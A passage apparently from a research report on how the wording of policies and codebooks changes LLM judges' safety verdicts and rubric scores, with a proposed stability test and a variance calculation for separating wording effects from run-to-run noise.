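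When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Every rewrite that kept the policy's meaning changed far fewer verdicts. The raters were following the policy, with some unwanted sensitivity to its wording. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that raters respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength.

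They also rate GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile", because 31% of the verdicts it changed under meaning-preserving rewrites were on clear cases. That percentage doesn't show how many verdicts changed. The rewrites caused no extra changes, so the changes that did occur may be ordinary variation between runs.

The effect on a measured rate depends on which way the verdicts change. Suppose a rater judges 300 of 1,000 records unsafe, and new wording changes 60 verdicts. If 30 change in each direction, the rate stays at 30%. If all 60 change from unsafe to safe, the rate falls to 24%, even though the agents' behavior is the same.

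Xinran Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. The measured rate of harmful responses for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Most of this range came from surface wording, since prompts with the same structure and the same description of the rater's role still differed by up to 20.1 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 prompts.

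When the rater's prompt changed, the safest and least safe models stayed the same, but some in the middle changed places. With one prompt, the rater judged 7.9% of GLM-5's responses harmful and 5.8% of Sonnet's. With another, it judged 15.0% of GLM-5's responses harmful and 16.8% of Sonnet's. A company could therefore report a large fall in unsafe behaviour, or a better ranking than a rival, when the main difference was the rater's prompt. Comparisons should use the same rater prompt for every model, and a benchmark should report the range of scores across several wordings.

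Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. Experts need to settle in the codebook whether a close paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful, because that is a question about the concept. Xinran Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which prompt was closest to the right rate. Unlike in the study by Weng and colleagues, annotators did not certify that the prompts were equivalent.

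The problem also depends on the combination of policy and rater. When Weng and colleagues used a second safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller models to the most sensitive. A good result with one codebook therefore doesn't guarantee a good result with another.

### A stability test for a refined codebook

A researcher can combine these methods to test a codebook before adopting it. For story complexity, the procedure would be:

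1. Set aside human-scored stories that played no part in building or calibrating the codebook. HANNA would leave about 120.
2. Generate the codebook five times from different samples of matched traces. The matched traces that Zhang and colleagues discard can supply new samples without more generator runs.
3. Take one of the five and write two paraphrases and a version with the levels in reverse order. A person should check that the meaning is the same.
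4. Write another version that reverses one rule. Before any scoring, have people mark the stories that the rule should affect.
5. Have the rater score every story three times with each of the nine versions.
6. Report the average and the spread of Kendall's tau, the MSE and the mean score, along with the share of stories whose scores change.

This takes 3,240 scoring calls, fewer than the 4,000 generator runs needed to build a five-level rubric.

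A good rule to reverse is the one in the refined complexity codebook that gives credit for ambitious ideas a story doesn't fully realise. The reversed rule would give no credit for them. Scores should then fall for stories with such ideas and stay about the same for the rest. If no scores change, the rater is probably ignoring the rule. If every score falls, the new wording has made the rater harsher in general.

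Repeated scores are needed to separate the effect of wording from random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two models scored the same responses 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs on the same question. But Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that repeated scores from one prompt measure only sampling noise, not the effect of wording. A rater could give identical scores every time it runs one prompt and still give different scores when the prompt is reworded.

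With R repeated scores per version, the variance due to wording is approximately

(variance of the versions' average scores) − (variance between repeats) / R.

For example, suppose a story's average scores from five codebooks have a variance of 0.30, and its repeated scores with the same codebook have a variance of 0.24. With three repeats per codebook, the variation between repeats adds 0.24 / 3 = 0.08 to the variance of the averages, so the variance due to wording is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The standard deviation is 0.47, so a different version of the codebook would typically move this story's score by about half a point.

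Points are a better measure of this spread than a reliability coefficient, which also depends on how much the texts differ. In Zhu's simulations, changing only the variety of the answers moved one common coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, while the rater's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

A report should include the mean score because tau doesn't measure overall severity. On the ASAP essays, Sunkavalli found that the two trained raters for each essay question differed in average severity by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, which is at most 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If the mean score varies by 0.3 points between versions of a codebook, the choice of version affects severity far more than the choice between two trained raters did.

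The spread in tau shows how much a researcher risks by generating only one codebook. Suppose the original codebook has a tau of 0.43, and five refined ones have taus of 0.51, 0.49, 0.47, 0.44 and 0.40. The refined codebooks have a mean tau of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so refinement helps on average, but one of the five is worse than the original. Five codebooks give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the taus follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.03 to 0.12.

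A researcher who wants to keep the best of the five wordings needs to test it on more scored stories, since part of its lead is probably luck. Locking its text, as RULERS does, wouldn't correct a poor choice. Averaging the scores from all five avoids the choice and, in the earlier example, would cut the variance due to wording from 0.22 to about 0.04, but every story would need five times as many scoring calls.
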